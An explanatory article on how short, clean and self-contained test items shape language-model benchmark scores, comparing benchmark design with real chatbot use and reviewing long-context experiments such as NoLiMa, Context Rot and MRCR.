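# How short inputs, clean prompts and separate tasks affect language-model benchmark scores

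## What a benchmark score reports and how test items are simplified

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies quote the scores when they release a new model. In many of the best-known benchmarks, the model has to read only a short text, the request is tidy and complete, and no task depends on another. Ordinary work rarely comes in that form, and critics often complain that such tests make models look more capable than they are.

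Benchmark results can affect funding and interest across a whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a speech-to-text benchmark from the US military's research agency showed in 1987 that the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, and the result helped make funding scarce for years. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-classification contest by a wide margin, and interest rose sharply again.

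### From item to score

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school-maths word problems, introduced by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had people write the problems by hand and kept about 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

In one benchmark item (a single task or question), a boy called Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will take to have 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 20 − 8 = 12 an hour, so he needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

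To run the test, an evaluator puts the item into a prompt, the request that the model receives, often with a line about how to set out the answer. Models read and write in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word, and everything a model has before it when it produces its next output is its context. Here the context is tiny, since the snowball item runs to fewer than 40 words. The model writes out its working and ends, with luck, on 5. A program then picks out the final number and compares it with the answer key. This is automatic grading: no person judges the individual reply. A match earns 1, anything else earns 0, and the benchmark score is the average:

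S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is the mark for item i and n is the number of items. A model that gets 930 of 1,000 items right scores 93%.

Checking only the final answer can give credit to solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues noted, and can also mark correct answers wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) records a GSM8K item about the latest time someone can start baking a cake, where the answer key was "2" and the grader marked "2:00pm" wrong.

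The 93% can be read in two ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the items are only a sample of that population. It also depends on what counts as similar. Results on a thousand short, tidy word problems can support a claim about other short, tidy word problems, but no statistical analysis of them will show what happens when the same sum appears in the middle of a long email thread.

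Some current tests are less simplified. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, describes an index that is a weighted average of nine tests. One test has 100 tasks about long PDF documents. In several others, the model works as an agent, acting in steps with tools such as a file editor or a browser. Those scores depend partly on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory. Tests that allow tools carry 70% of the index's weight. Because benchmarks differ in these ways, critics of short, clean, separate items need to specify which benchmark they mean.

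### The three simplifications

Calling an input short describes only its length. A 200-page contract in which every clause matters is long but has no padding, and a two-line text message can be messy. This matters for experiments because a researcher who surrounds a question with unrelated pages changes both the input's length and the share of it that bears on the question.

"Clean" is a looser term that covers three properties, and a prompt can have any of them without the others. A prompt is clean in wording if its spelling, grammar and layout are correct. It is clean in completeness if it is fully specified, meaning that it contains everything needed to determine a correct answer. An underspecified prompt leaves something out, as when a well-written request omits the deadline. A prompt is clean in relevance if it has no distractors, which are material that the task does not need.

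A separate task is one whose outcome doesn't affect any other task. It can still have several steps. Each step of Jay's problem depends on the one before, but getting the problem wrong doesn't put a model at a disadvantage on the next item. Tasks can also be separate within a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) describes most multi-turn tests as "episodic", meaning that the turns may be related but an evaluator can still mark each one in isolation. In chained tasks, each task starts from the result of the one before. The tester partly chooses where one task ends and the next begins.

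We can remove each of these properties from Jay's problem in turn. Suppose the problem were spread across thirty pages of family messages, with the snowball rate on page 4, the melting rate on page 19 and the target on page 27. The answer would still be 5 hours and no fact would be missing, but the model would have to find three sentences and see that they belong together.

Or keep it short and spoil the wording: "jay maks 20 snowbals a hr but 2 melt evry 15 min, how long til 60". Most people would hardly slow down. A distractor is a different sort of spoiling. Add that Jay's sister made 35 snowballs last winter, and the prompt is well written and complete, with one tempting number too many. (The original already has a harmless distractor, since the sister plays no part in the sum.)

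Leaving out a fact causes more trouble, for the tester as well as the model. The question has no answer without the target of 60. If only the melting is left out, the answer is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours, which is correct for the question as written but wrong for Jay. The tester can't use the answer key to decide whether the model should get a mark for that answer or should have asked if the snowballs would melt. The tester must first decide what counts as a good reply to an incomplete request. Laban and Hayashi gave models this item piece by piece over several messages, so the missing facts did eventually arrive.

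A prompt can also be more or less complete. The official answer assumes that snowballs appear and melt at a steady average rate. If exactly two melt at the end of each quarter of an hour, Jay has 57 left after 4 hours 45 minutes and reaches 60 nine minutes later, at 4 hours 54 minutes. The prompt looks complete partly because schoolchildren know which reading the teacher wants.

Finally, the problem can be one step of a larger job. The fight begins at 2 p.m., and Jay wants to know how long he needs, when to start, and how many snowballs he and his sister will each have. The correct plan is 5 hours, a 9 a.m. start and 30 each. A model that leaves out the melting gives 3 hours and an 11 a.m. start, and by 2 p.m. Jay has only 36 snowballs, or 18 each. The same error on a separate item would lose one mark out of a thousand, but here it makes the whole plan fail.

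### Why designers simplify

The most obvious reason to simplify test items is that it makes them easier to grade. A program can mark a thousand numerical answers in seconds, but open-ended writing, such as an invitation to a snowball fight, needs readers, who will disagree. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which compares a reply with a stored answer. Automatic grading also requires fewer resources. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automatically graded tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that these tests cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

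Repeatability and fair comparison matter as much. Two models being compared should face the same questions under the same marking, and a second laboratory should be able to rerun the test. Live users make this difficult because no two of them write the same thing. Laban and Hayashi therefore used a user simulator, a model that plays the human. Real people would have produced more natural conversations but made the experiment harder to scale and reproduce.

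Separate tasks have a statistical advantage too. With 1,000 independent items and a score of 93%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. If the same items came in 100 chains of ten, and each chain succeeded or failed as a whole, there would be only 100 independent results, and the standard error would rise to about 2.6 points. The tester would collect the same number of answers but learn less about which model is better.

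A more principled reason for simplifying a test item is to isolate one skill. A model that fails a long, misspelt, incomplete maths problem may be bad at maths, at finding the relevant information, or at guessing what people mean, and an evaluator can't tell which from a score of zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, suggests refining instructions to reduce ambiguity when the aim is to find out what a model can do. But it also asks evaluators to match the prompts, style of interaction and complexity of real use as far as is practical. These two recommendations are in tension, and which should take priority depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The guide also warns that automation favours whatever a machine can readily score. A designer who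 starts by asking what a program can mark may end up testing something other than what they set out to test.

### Validity, and why clean does not mean easy

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, illustrates this with LinkedIn, which tells players of its puzzle games that they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. The games may time players accurately, but solving a sudoku quickly doesn't show that someone has superior intelligence.

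Language-model benchmarks are usually meant to measure an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that nobody can measure directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. In their review *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is exact match. They judge GSM8K generally valid for school maths but are more hesitant about treating the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

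One standard check, called convergent validity, is whether several tests of the same ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates this with a handful of mathematics benchmarks. The check is sensible, but tests that all use short, clean, separate items can agree closely and still provide little evidence about how a model handles untidy work. Their agreement does not establish ecological validity, which is the resemblance between a test and the setting where people will use the model.

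A clean task can still be hard. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every GSM8K problem, but in 2021 Cobbe and colleagues roughly extrapolated that a model trained in the usual way at the time would need 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of them. That is about 57,000 times as many as the largest model they trained had. Today's research-level mathematics problems can be stated just as cleanly and be far harder.

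Flaws in a test can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to ability. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which physicists re-examined six physics benchmarks. Wrong answer keys, faulty grading or ambiguous questions accounted for most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong. After the physicists repaired or removed the bad questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The two figures do not describe quite the same test, because some questions were removed, but the direction of the change is clear enough. An underspecified prompt is a fair test only when the marking allows for what has been left out, but these questions were ambiguous by accident and their keys accepted only one answer.

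### Three claims in the word "flatter"

People who say that benchmarks make models look better than they are may mean that the scores are too high, that progress looks faster than it is, or that the wrong model ranks first. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% on clean test items, and its successor scores 90% a year later. On messy versions of the same items, which represent real work, they score 40% and 70%. The clean test overstates both models' performance on real work by 20 points but measures the 30-point improvement correctly. If the successor scored only 50% on the messy items, the clean test would overstate the improvement too. A rival that scored 85% on clean items and 75% on messy ones would rank lower on the benchmark than the original successor (90% clean, 70% messy), despite doing better at real work.

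In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) is sure that models face a "messiness tax" in real use but doubts that it slows their progress. Barak suggests that the tax may simply multiply the length of task models can handle by a constant c below 1. If that length starts at h₀ on clean tasks and doubles every d months, then after t months it is h₀ × 2^(t/d) on clean tasks and c × h₀ × 2^(t/d) on messy ones. Both lengths double every d months. With c = 1/8, messy work would stay three doublings behind clean work. This is Barak's personal judgement, and the rates of progress on clean and messy tasks would differ if the tax changed over time.

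The most reassuring evidence about rankings comes from image recognition. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo uses this result to distinguish a benchmark's value for guiding research from its value as proof that a system is ready for use. However, the new images tested the same kind of task, and moving to a long document or a series of connected tasks is a bigger change.

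In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt points out that today's language models train on huge and largely unknown collections of web text, so some have trained more than others on tasks like those in the test. A weaker model may therefore score higher than a stronger one. In a popular ranking that averages results over many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order of the top models, even though the top models themselves are unchanged.

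## Surveys comparing benchmarks with real use

Critics of short, clean, separate test items assume that real requests are longer, messier and more connected. Researchers have checked parts of this assumption by reading many benchmark papers and collecting messages people send to chatbots. The assumption is weakest on length, since many real messages are shorter than Jay's snowball problem. It is better supported on completeness, though the figures are rough.

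### What 445 benchmark papers contain

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmarks are designed. They began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for articles about both benchmarks and language models cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out off-topic articles, and 29 expert reviewers went through the remaining 522 and kept 445. Included articles had to introduce a new benchmark, or substantially change an old one, and report how language models did on it.

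One reviewer answered a long questionnaire about each article, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 articles. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer someone's question. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used nothing else. One example is a fictional conversation among several people, followed by questions about what each of them believes. Many benchmarks fell somewhere in between: 32.3% used partly real tasks, such as real people's shopping requests on a mock website, and 36.9% used what the reviewers called representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions. (A benchmark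 could fall into more than one category.)

The review is good evidence that benchmark tasks are artificial, but only indirect evidence that they are simplified in the ways critics usually mean. The questionnaire had no item on input length, spelling or irrelevant material, and an artificial task can still be long or messy. A made-up conversation, for example, can run for pages and be full of misunderstandings.

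The review by Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, in which designers use whatever dataset is readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part, although its recommendations give 27.0% as the overall figure. Their example is AIME, an American maths competition that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from old AIME papers contains the same easy numbers, and high scores on it won't show how a model copes with awkward ones.

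The review also gives an obscure benchmark as much weight as one that every company quotes. It leaves out tests that companies release without going through a conference, and some newer tests look much more like paid work. Epoch AI's page on the *Remote Labor Index* benchmark describes 240 freelance projects that represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or more than 25 hours each on average. An agent attempts each project from start to finish.

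The Remote Labor Index's tasks are long, but they are still separate. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines this benchmark and two similar tests of digital work outside programming, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to correlate with practical usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well-defined and self-contained for a high score to show that a model could take over a whole job.

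### What people send to chatbots

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations. They gathered 1 million conversations with over 2.5 million turns, or about 2.5 turns each. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports an average of 2 turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection. With an average that low, many conversations probably end after one question and one answer, much as a benchmark item does.

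These conversations also contain few words. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which introduces a newer set of conversations, reports that nearly 60% of WildChat conversations and over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M are under 1,000 tokens, including the model's replies. In the ThoughtTrace data, the median user message is 13 tokens, or roughly ten words.

Many ThoughtTrace conversations have between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, and some have more than 10,000, but users write little of that text. A typical model reply has about 561 tokens and a typical user message has 13, so most of the context is the model's own writing. Benchmarks of single questions don't test models on contexts made up mostly of their own earlier replies, however long the questions are.

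Typical prompt length also depends on the product. *Search Arena* (2025) has about 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web, and its average prompt is about a tenth as long as WildChat's. People who have a search tool are more likely to ask for current facts, which takes few words. Averages and medians can also differ a lot, because a few users who paste in whole documents raise the average but barely change the median.

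Public chat logs probably leave out much of the long, connected work people do with models. Someone who has agreed to let researchers collect a conversation has an obvious reason not to paste in a client's contract. The logs also don't show what an agent has to read when it works through a company's files. They are decent evidence about casual chatbot use, but not a representative sample of everything people do with models.

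In multi-turn conversations, the turns often depend on each other. *Naturally Occurring Feedback* reports that 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, and 454 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, contained user feedback on what the model had done so far. In these conversations, the model's next task depends partly on its earlier performance, so they are closer to chained tasks than to separate questions.

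Real requests also leave out information, though it is hard to say how often. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 600 English requests of at least three words from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4 classify them by how much was missing. GPT-4 labelled more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that they lacked something important and would be difficult to answer well without it. (The figure in the paper's conclusion is over 25%.) One of these requests asked for places to park near 72nd Street without mentioning a city, a price or a length of stay.

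GPT-4 labelled 23% of the real requests as severely underspecified, but it is unclear how many of those labels were right. Herlihy and colleagues tested it on artificial requests for films, gifts and plants, where they knew exactly what they had left out. It caught only 13.9% of the severely underspecified requests, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At those rates, it would have labelled at most 13.9% of the real requests as severely underspecified, even if all of them had been. It must therefore have behaved differently on real requests, so the test reveals little about the accuracy of those labels and doesn't show that the true share is far above 23%.

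So the 23% is only a rough sign that incomplete requests are common. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that novices leave out more, because many OpenAssistant users had experience writing prompts. They also accept that reasonable people may disagree about whether a request is underspecified when they don't know what the user wanted.

The table puts these figures next to four benchmarks.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Real conversations |
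|---|---|---|
| Length | GSM8K: under 40 words for the snowball item. Remote Labor Index: over 25 hours of professional work per project on average, from Epoch AI's totals | Median user message of 13 tokens in *ThoughtTrace*. Under 1,000 tokens in total for nearly 60% of WildChat conversations and over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Turns | GSM8K: one question and one answer. Remote Labor Index: one project, which the agent attempts from start to finish | About 2.5 per conversation in WildChat and 2 in LMSYS-Chat-1M |
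| Completeness | GSM8K: enough information for a single stored answer. Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents: well-defined tasks, in the judgement of Brand and Burnham | More than 23% of sampled OpenAssistant requests severely underspecified, by GPT-4's labels in Herlihy and colleagues |

The lengths are given in different units. Hours of work don't measure how much a model has to read at the start, since a project that takes a professional 25 hours may come with a long or short brief.

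### Which uses and jobs benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks can also differ from real use in subject matter. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published data matching over four million prompts to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) sorted the 100 most common tasks, which made up just over half of all use, into six kinds of help. They then looked for benchmarks that tested each kind, starting with about twenty that AI companies commonly cite.

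Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work, a common use of language models, or for data structuring, a much less common one. Reviewing work, such as correcting homework or suggesting improvements to an email, was relevant to 58.9% of the use they examined, second only to technical help at 65.1%. Data structuring, such as changing a list of references from one citation style to another, was relevant to 4.0%.

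Even the gap in coverage of reviewing is probably smaller than it looks. Miller and Tang let one task count as several kinds of help, but they assigned each benchmark only to the kind it tested most directly. Correcting errors in existing software therefore counts as both technical help and reviewing, while SWE-bench, in which models try to resolve problems reported in real software projects, counts only as technical help. If benchmarks could also count as several kinds, reviewing would have had at least some coverage.

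Benchmarks also differ from real use in the form of their questions. Miller and Tang point out that MMLU, an often-cited suite of academic questions, gives the model fixed options to choose from, whereas people normally ask questions without listing possible answers. Bean and colleagues found multiple-choice items in 40.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O*NET's fields of work and skills, and reported about 90% agreement when two people checked 90 examples.

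Programming dominated the benchmarks surveyed. Computer and mathematical jobs account for only 7.6% of US employment, but that field had 8,622 benchmark examples, according to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study. Management had roughly 270, although 88% of management work is digital, and legal work had fewer still. Wang and colleagues think designers have favoured areas where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. If so, the preference for clean tasks has affected which jobs get tested as well as what the tests look like.

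Wang and colleagues also counted the skills that each task needs. About 27% of tasks needed only one, while 32.6% needed four or more, so agent benchmarks include both simple and complex tasks. Tasks written by people, such as those in GDPval, tended to involve a wider mix of skills than automatically generated ones. Very few tasks in any of the benchmarks involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs and is often how workers clarify vague requests.

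A count of skills or steps doesn't show whether one task depends on the result of another. Wang and colleagues left that kind of complexity out of their main measure because they considered it too hard to estimate from benchmark descriptions. Their mapping therefore provides little evidence about whether benchmark tasks are unusually separate, though it provides strong evidence about which jobs benchmarks neglect.

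Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applies a similar method to 29 benchmarks and 923 US occupations. An AI judge matches benchmark prompts to O*NET tasks, and a task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 occupations have any covered tasks. Coverage is good for lawyers but almost absent for legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

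The 90% is a share of all working hours, including hours of physical work that nobody gives to a chatbot, such as laying bricks or lifting patients, so it is less damning than it sounds. In selecting its 29 benchmarks, Mercor also left out tests that only ask questions and tests on which the best models already score near the maximum. It limited the number from each group of occupations, largely because popular benchmarks contain so much software engineering. Mercor warns that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, by an amount that is hard to estimate, and calls the results provisional.

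Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding gaps. It advertises in *Frontier data for frontier AI* that it develops benchmarks and datasets for AI laboratories. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced a $750 million funding round to expand its evaluation and training business. This interest does not make the counts wrong, and Wang and colleagues found the same tilt towards software in their academic mapping. But Mercor chose both the benchmarks and the five-prompt rule, and both choices affect the headline figure.

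### What differences in content leave open

This evidence describes what benchmarks contain, but it doesn't show how more realistic content would change a model's score. A model might handle the vague parking request as well as a precise one, in which case the difference wouldn't matter much. Likewise, the lack of a benchmark for court clerks leaves it uncertain how well models do a clerk's work, but it isn't evidence that they do it badly.

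*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that there is rarely good reason to believe that a benchmark predicts performance on related real tasks. This is a fair objection to quoting a score as proof of usefulness, but it doesn't show that models perform worse in real use. To show that, researchers need results from both settings, such as a model's marks on a medical exam and its record when doctors use it.

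Few benchmark papers compare their benchmark with real use. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the counts in their appendix suggest that most of these were benchmarks the reviewers had already classed as realistic. The appendix lists 119 of those and only 23 benchmarks that made an actual comparison.

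## Experiments that lengthen the input

Researchers can test the effect of length directly. They take a question that a model already answers well and add text around it without changing the question or its correct answer. Any drop in score must then come from the added text.

Some of these experiments also try to separate the effect of length from the effect of relevant text making up a smaller share of the input. Repeated edits to one long document and irrelevant facts in short problems raise different issues.

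### What the model has to find

In the oldest design, researchers hide one sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack") and ask the model to retrieve it. The question usually repeats words from the needle. If the needle is "Jay's snowball target is 60" and the question is "What is Jay's snowball target?", the model can find the answer by matching words.

A sentence that shares no words with the question is harder to find, because the model has to know what connects the two. Combining facts from different places is also harder, since missing one fact can make the answer wrong. Suppose a model finds any single fact 95% of the time, and its misses are independent. It will find all three of Jay's facts about 86% of the time (0.95³), but all of eight facts only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

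Simple needle tests have now mostly fallen out of use. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) had already criticised them as a poor proxy for real tasks. RULER, a benchmark from the same year, added harder tests. As danjcleary explains in *Do long context windows actually work?*, it has 13 kinds of task, some of which require following a chain of references or combining many small facts. GPT-4 stayed above RULER's pass mark on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. The pass mark was 85.6%, the score of a much weaker model on texts of 4,000 tokens.

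### A simplified attention calculation

Part of the difficulty may come from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to produce the next one. The model gives each earlier token a relevance score, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of that score, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all the tokens, so that the final weights add up to 1.

Suppose one token is relevant, and its score exceeds the score of each of n other tokens by d. Its weight is then

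w = e^d / (e^d + n)

With d = 10, e^d is about 22,000. Among 1,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets a weight of 22,000 / 23,000, or about 0.96. Among 100,000 others, it gets 22,000 / 122,000, or about 0.18. Its weight falls because there are a hundred times as many other tokens, even though each of them still has a weight near zero and the relevant token's score hasn't changed.

A larger lead protects against this. With d = 15, the weight among 100,000 other tokens is still 0.97. A question that repeats the needle's words plausibly gives the needle a larger lead than one that refers to it only indirectly, which would explain why the easy tests stay easy on very long inputs.

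The toy model is much simpler than a real one. Real models repeat this calculation over many layers, with different scores each time, and training can increase the lead that relevant tokens have. The other tokens' scores also vary, and a single good distractor can take as much weight as thousands of low-scoring tokens. A token with a weight of 0.18 may still far outweigh any other single token, and that may be enough for later layers to use it, so the weight isn't the probability of a correct answer. The calculation also ignores the tokens' positions, which matter too.

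### When the question and the needle share no words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that removes the words shared by the question and the needle. In one needle, a character named Yuki lives next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. Asking about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden, adds another step.

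"NoLiMa: Long-Context Evaluation Beyond Literal Matching" tested 13 models whose makers advertised that they could take inputs of at least 128,000 tokens. Most did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens, but by 32,000 tokens most had lost more than half of their short-text score. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also declined on the benchmark's hardest items.

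In a control where the question used the needle's own wording, one model still answered 98.5% correctly at 32,000 tokens. The same model got 56.2% at the same length when the question needed one step of association. Length by itself therefore did little harm here, but it did a lot of harm when the question gave the model no words to match.

Small models still score lower on longer inputs. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000 on NoLiMa. On a question-answering task from RULER, it fell less over the same range, from 86.4% to 77.0%. The paper's remedy, which adjusts how the model represents word positions, raised the NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the model still lost about half its score between the two lengths.

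### Taking away the search

In NoLiMa, a model may fail because it never finds the needle. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to make the facts as easy to find as possible. They put everything needed to solve a problem in one block at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with Paul Graham's essays. The problems came from GSM8K (which includes the problem about Jay's snowballs), MMLU and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They also wrote a task that gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

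In separate runs, two small open models had to recite each problem, and any error counted as a failure. With inputs padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as well as it did without padding, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2 percentage points.

The essays may have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. In one example problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. The model correctly gave 146 for x3 when the problem was short. With 25,000 spaces added, it worked out that x2 was 100, but three steps later it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

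Next they masked the filler, so the model couldn't attend to it. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score fell from 97% to 47% on the variable sums and from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K. The simplified attention calculation can't explain this loss, because masked tokens receive no weight and n is no larger than before. Du and colleagues connect the loss to a bias in training that leaves models less able to handle some positions in a text than others.

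The larger commercial models did much better. With 30,000 spaces in the gap, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude was the exception. It lost 67.6 points on MMLU and scored 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that it often didn't choose an option, perhaps because so much blank space looked like a missing document.

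The "perfect retrieval" of the title applies only to the two small models, because Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on the commercial ones, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs. It also means only that a model can recite a problem when told to; the model may still fail to use that information when solving the problem. Their remedy fits this interpretation. The model first recites the relevant facts, then solves the problem from its recitation alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the gap, this raised the GSM8K score of the other small model, Mistral-7B, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points from it on RULER questions.

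*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, attributing errors to models' failure to find the relevant text rather than to read it. It extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Du and colleagues put the facts where a model would find them most easily. In practice, relevant facts are often more scattered; the relevant clauses in a contract, for example, are rarely all on the first page.

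### *Context Rot* and who published it

The best-known work is probably Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It lengthened the input while keeping the task equally difficult. Models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying text. According to Seven Mental's *Context Rot*, a set of notes on the study, models could match a needle to a loosely related question when the text was short, but did worse as it grew. This agrees with NoLiMa's results.

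In an experiment closer to ordinary use, models answered questions about a user's past chats. They did clearly better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when given a history of about 113,000 tokens.

Chroma sells retrieval software, which searches a collection of documents and passes only the relevant passages to a model, so the company benefits if customers distrust long inputs. Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote the report, and two of them are founders of Chroma, one of whom is its chief executive. Academic researchers found losses of the same sort, so this commercial interest isn't a good reason to dismiss the results. Their age is a bigger problem, because all the models named above have successors that handle long inputs far better.

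### How the newest models do

MRCR, a test from OpenAI, gives a model a long conversation in which the user asks several times for similar pieces of writing, such as poems about the same animal. The model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the third poem. The eight-needle version has eight such requests.

In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models advertised as accepting a million tokens. At that length, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the eight-needle version and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. By September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 96.3% in that range, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about AI, thought that OpenAI might have solved one of the field's long-standing problems.

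The table gives scores for the same model at two lengths.

| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks, several steps | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
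| GraphWalks, several steps | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% (4,000) | 17.2% (32,000) |
| NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B | 30.6% (4,000) | 4.0% (32,000) |

The input in GraphWalks is a long list of links in a network. In the harder version, described in LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, the model performs a breadth-first search, working outwards from a starting point one step at a time. An easier version asks only which points link directly to a given one. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the easier version and 79.4 on the search, according to Agentpedia, a site that summarised Anthropic's June 2026 system card (its published report on a new model). The model could evidently find individual links in a text of that size, and lost marks mainly when it had to combine many of them.

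The best models now lose almost no accuracy when they look for a particular passage in a very long text. In mid-2026 they still lost accuracy when they had to combine many scattered facts, and small models still lose a lot when the question shares no words with the passage they need to find. OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes an MRCR result but no GraphWalks score, so it doesn't show whether the latest models still lose accuracy when combining facts.

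At least on needle tests, short inputs made models look better than they were but made recent progress look slower. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, already scored 98.2% on a needle test at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which left almost no room for improvement. On the long version, scores rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months.

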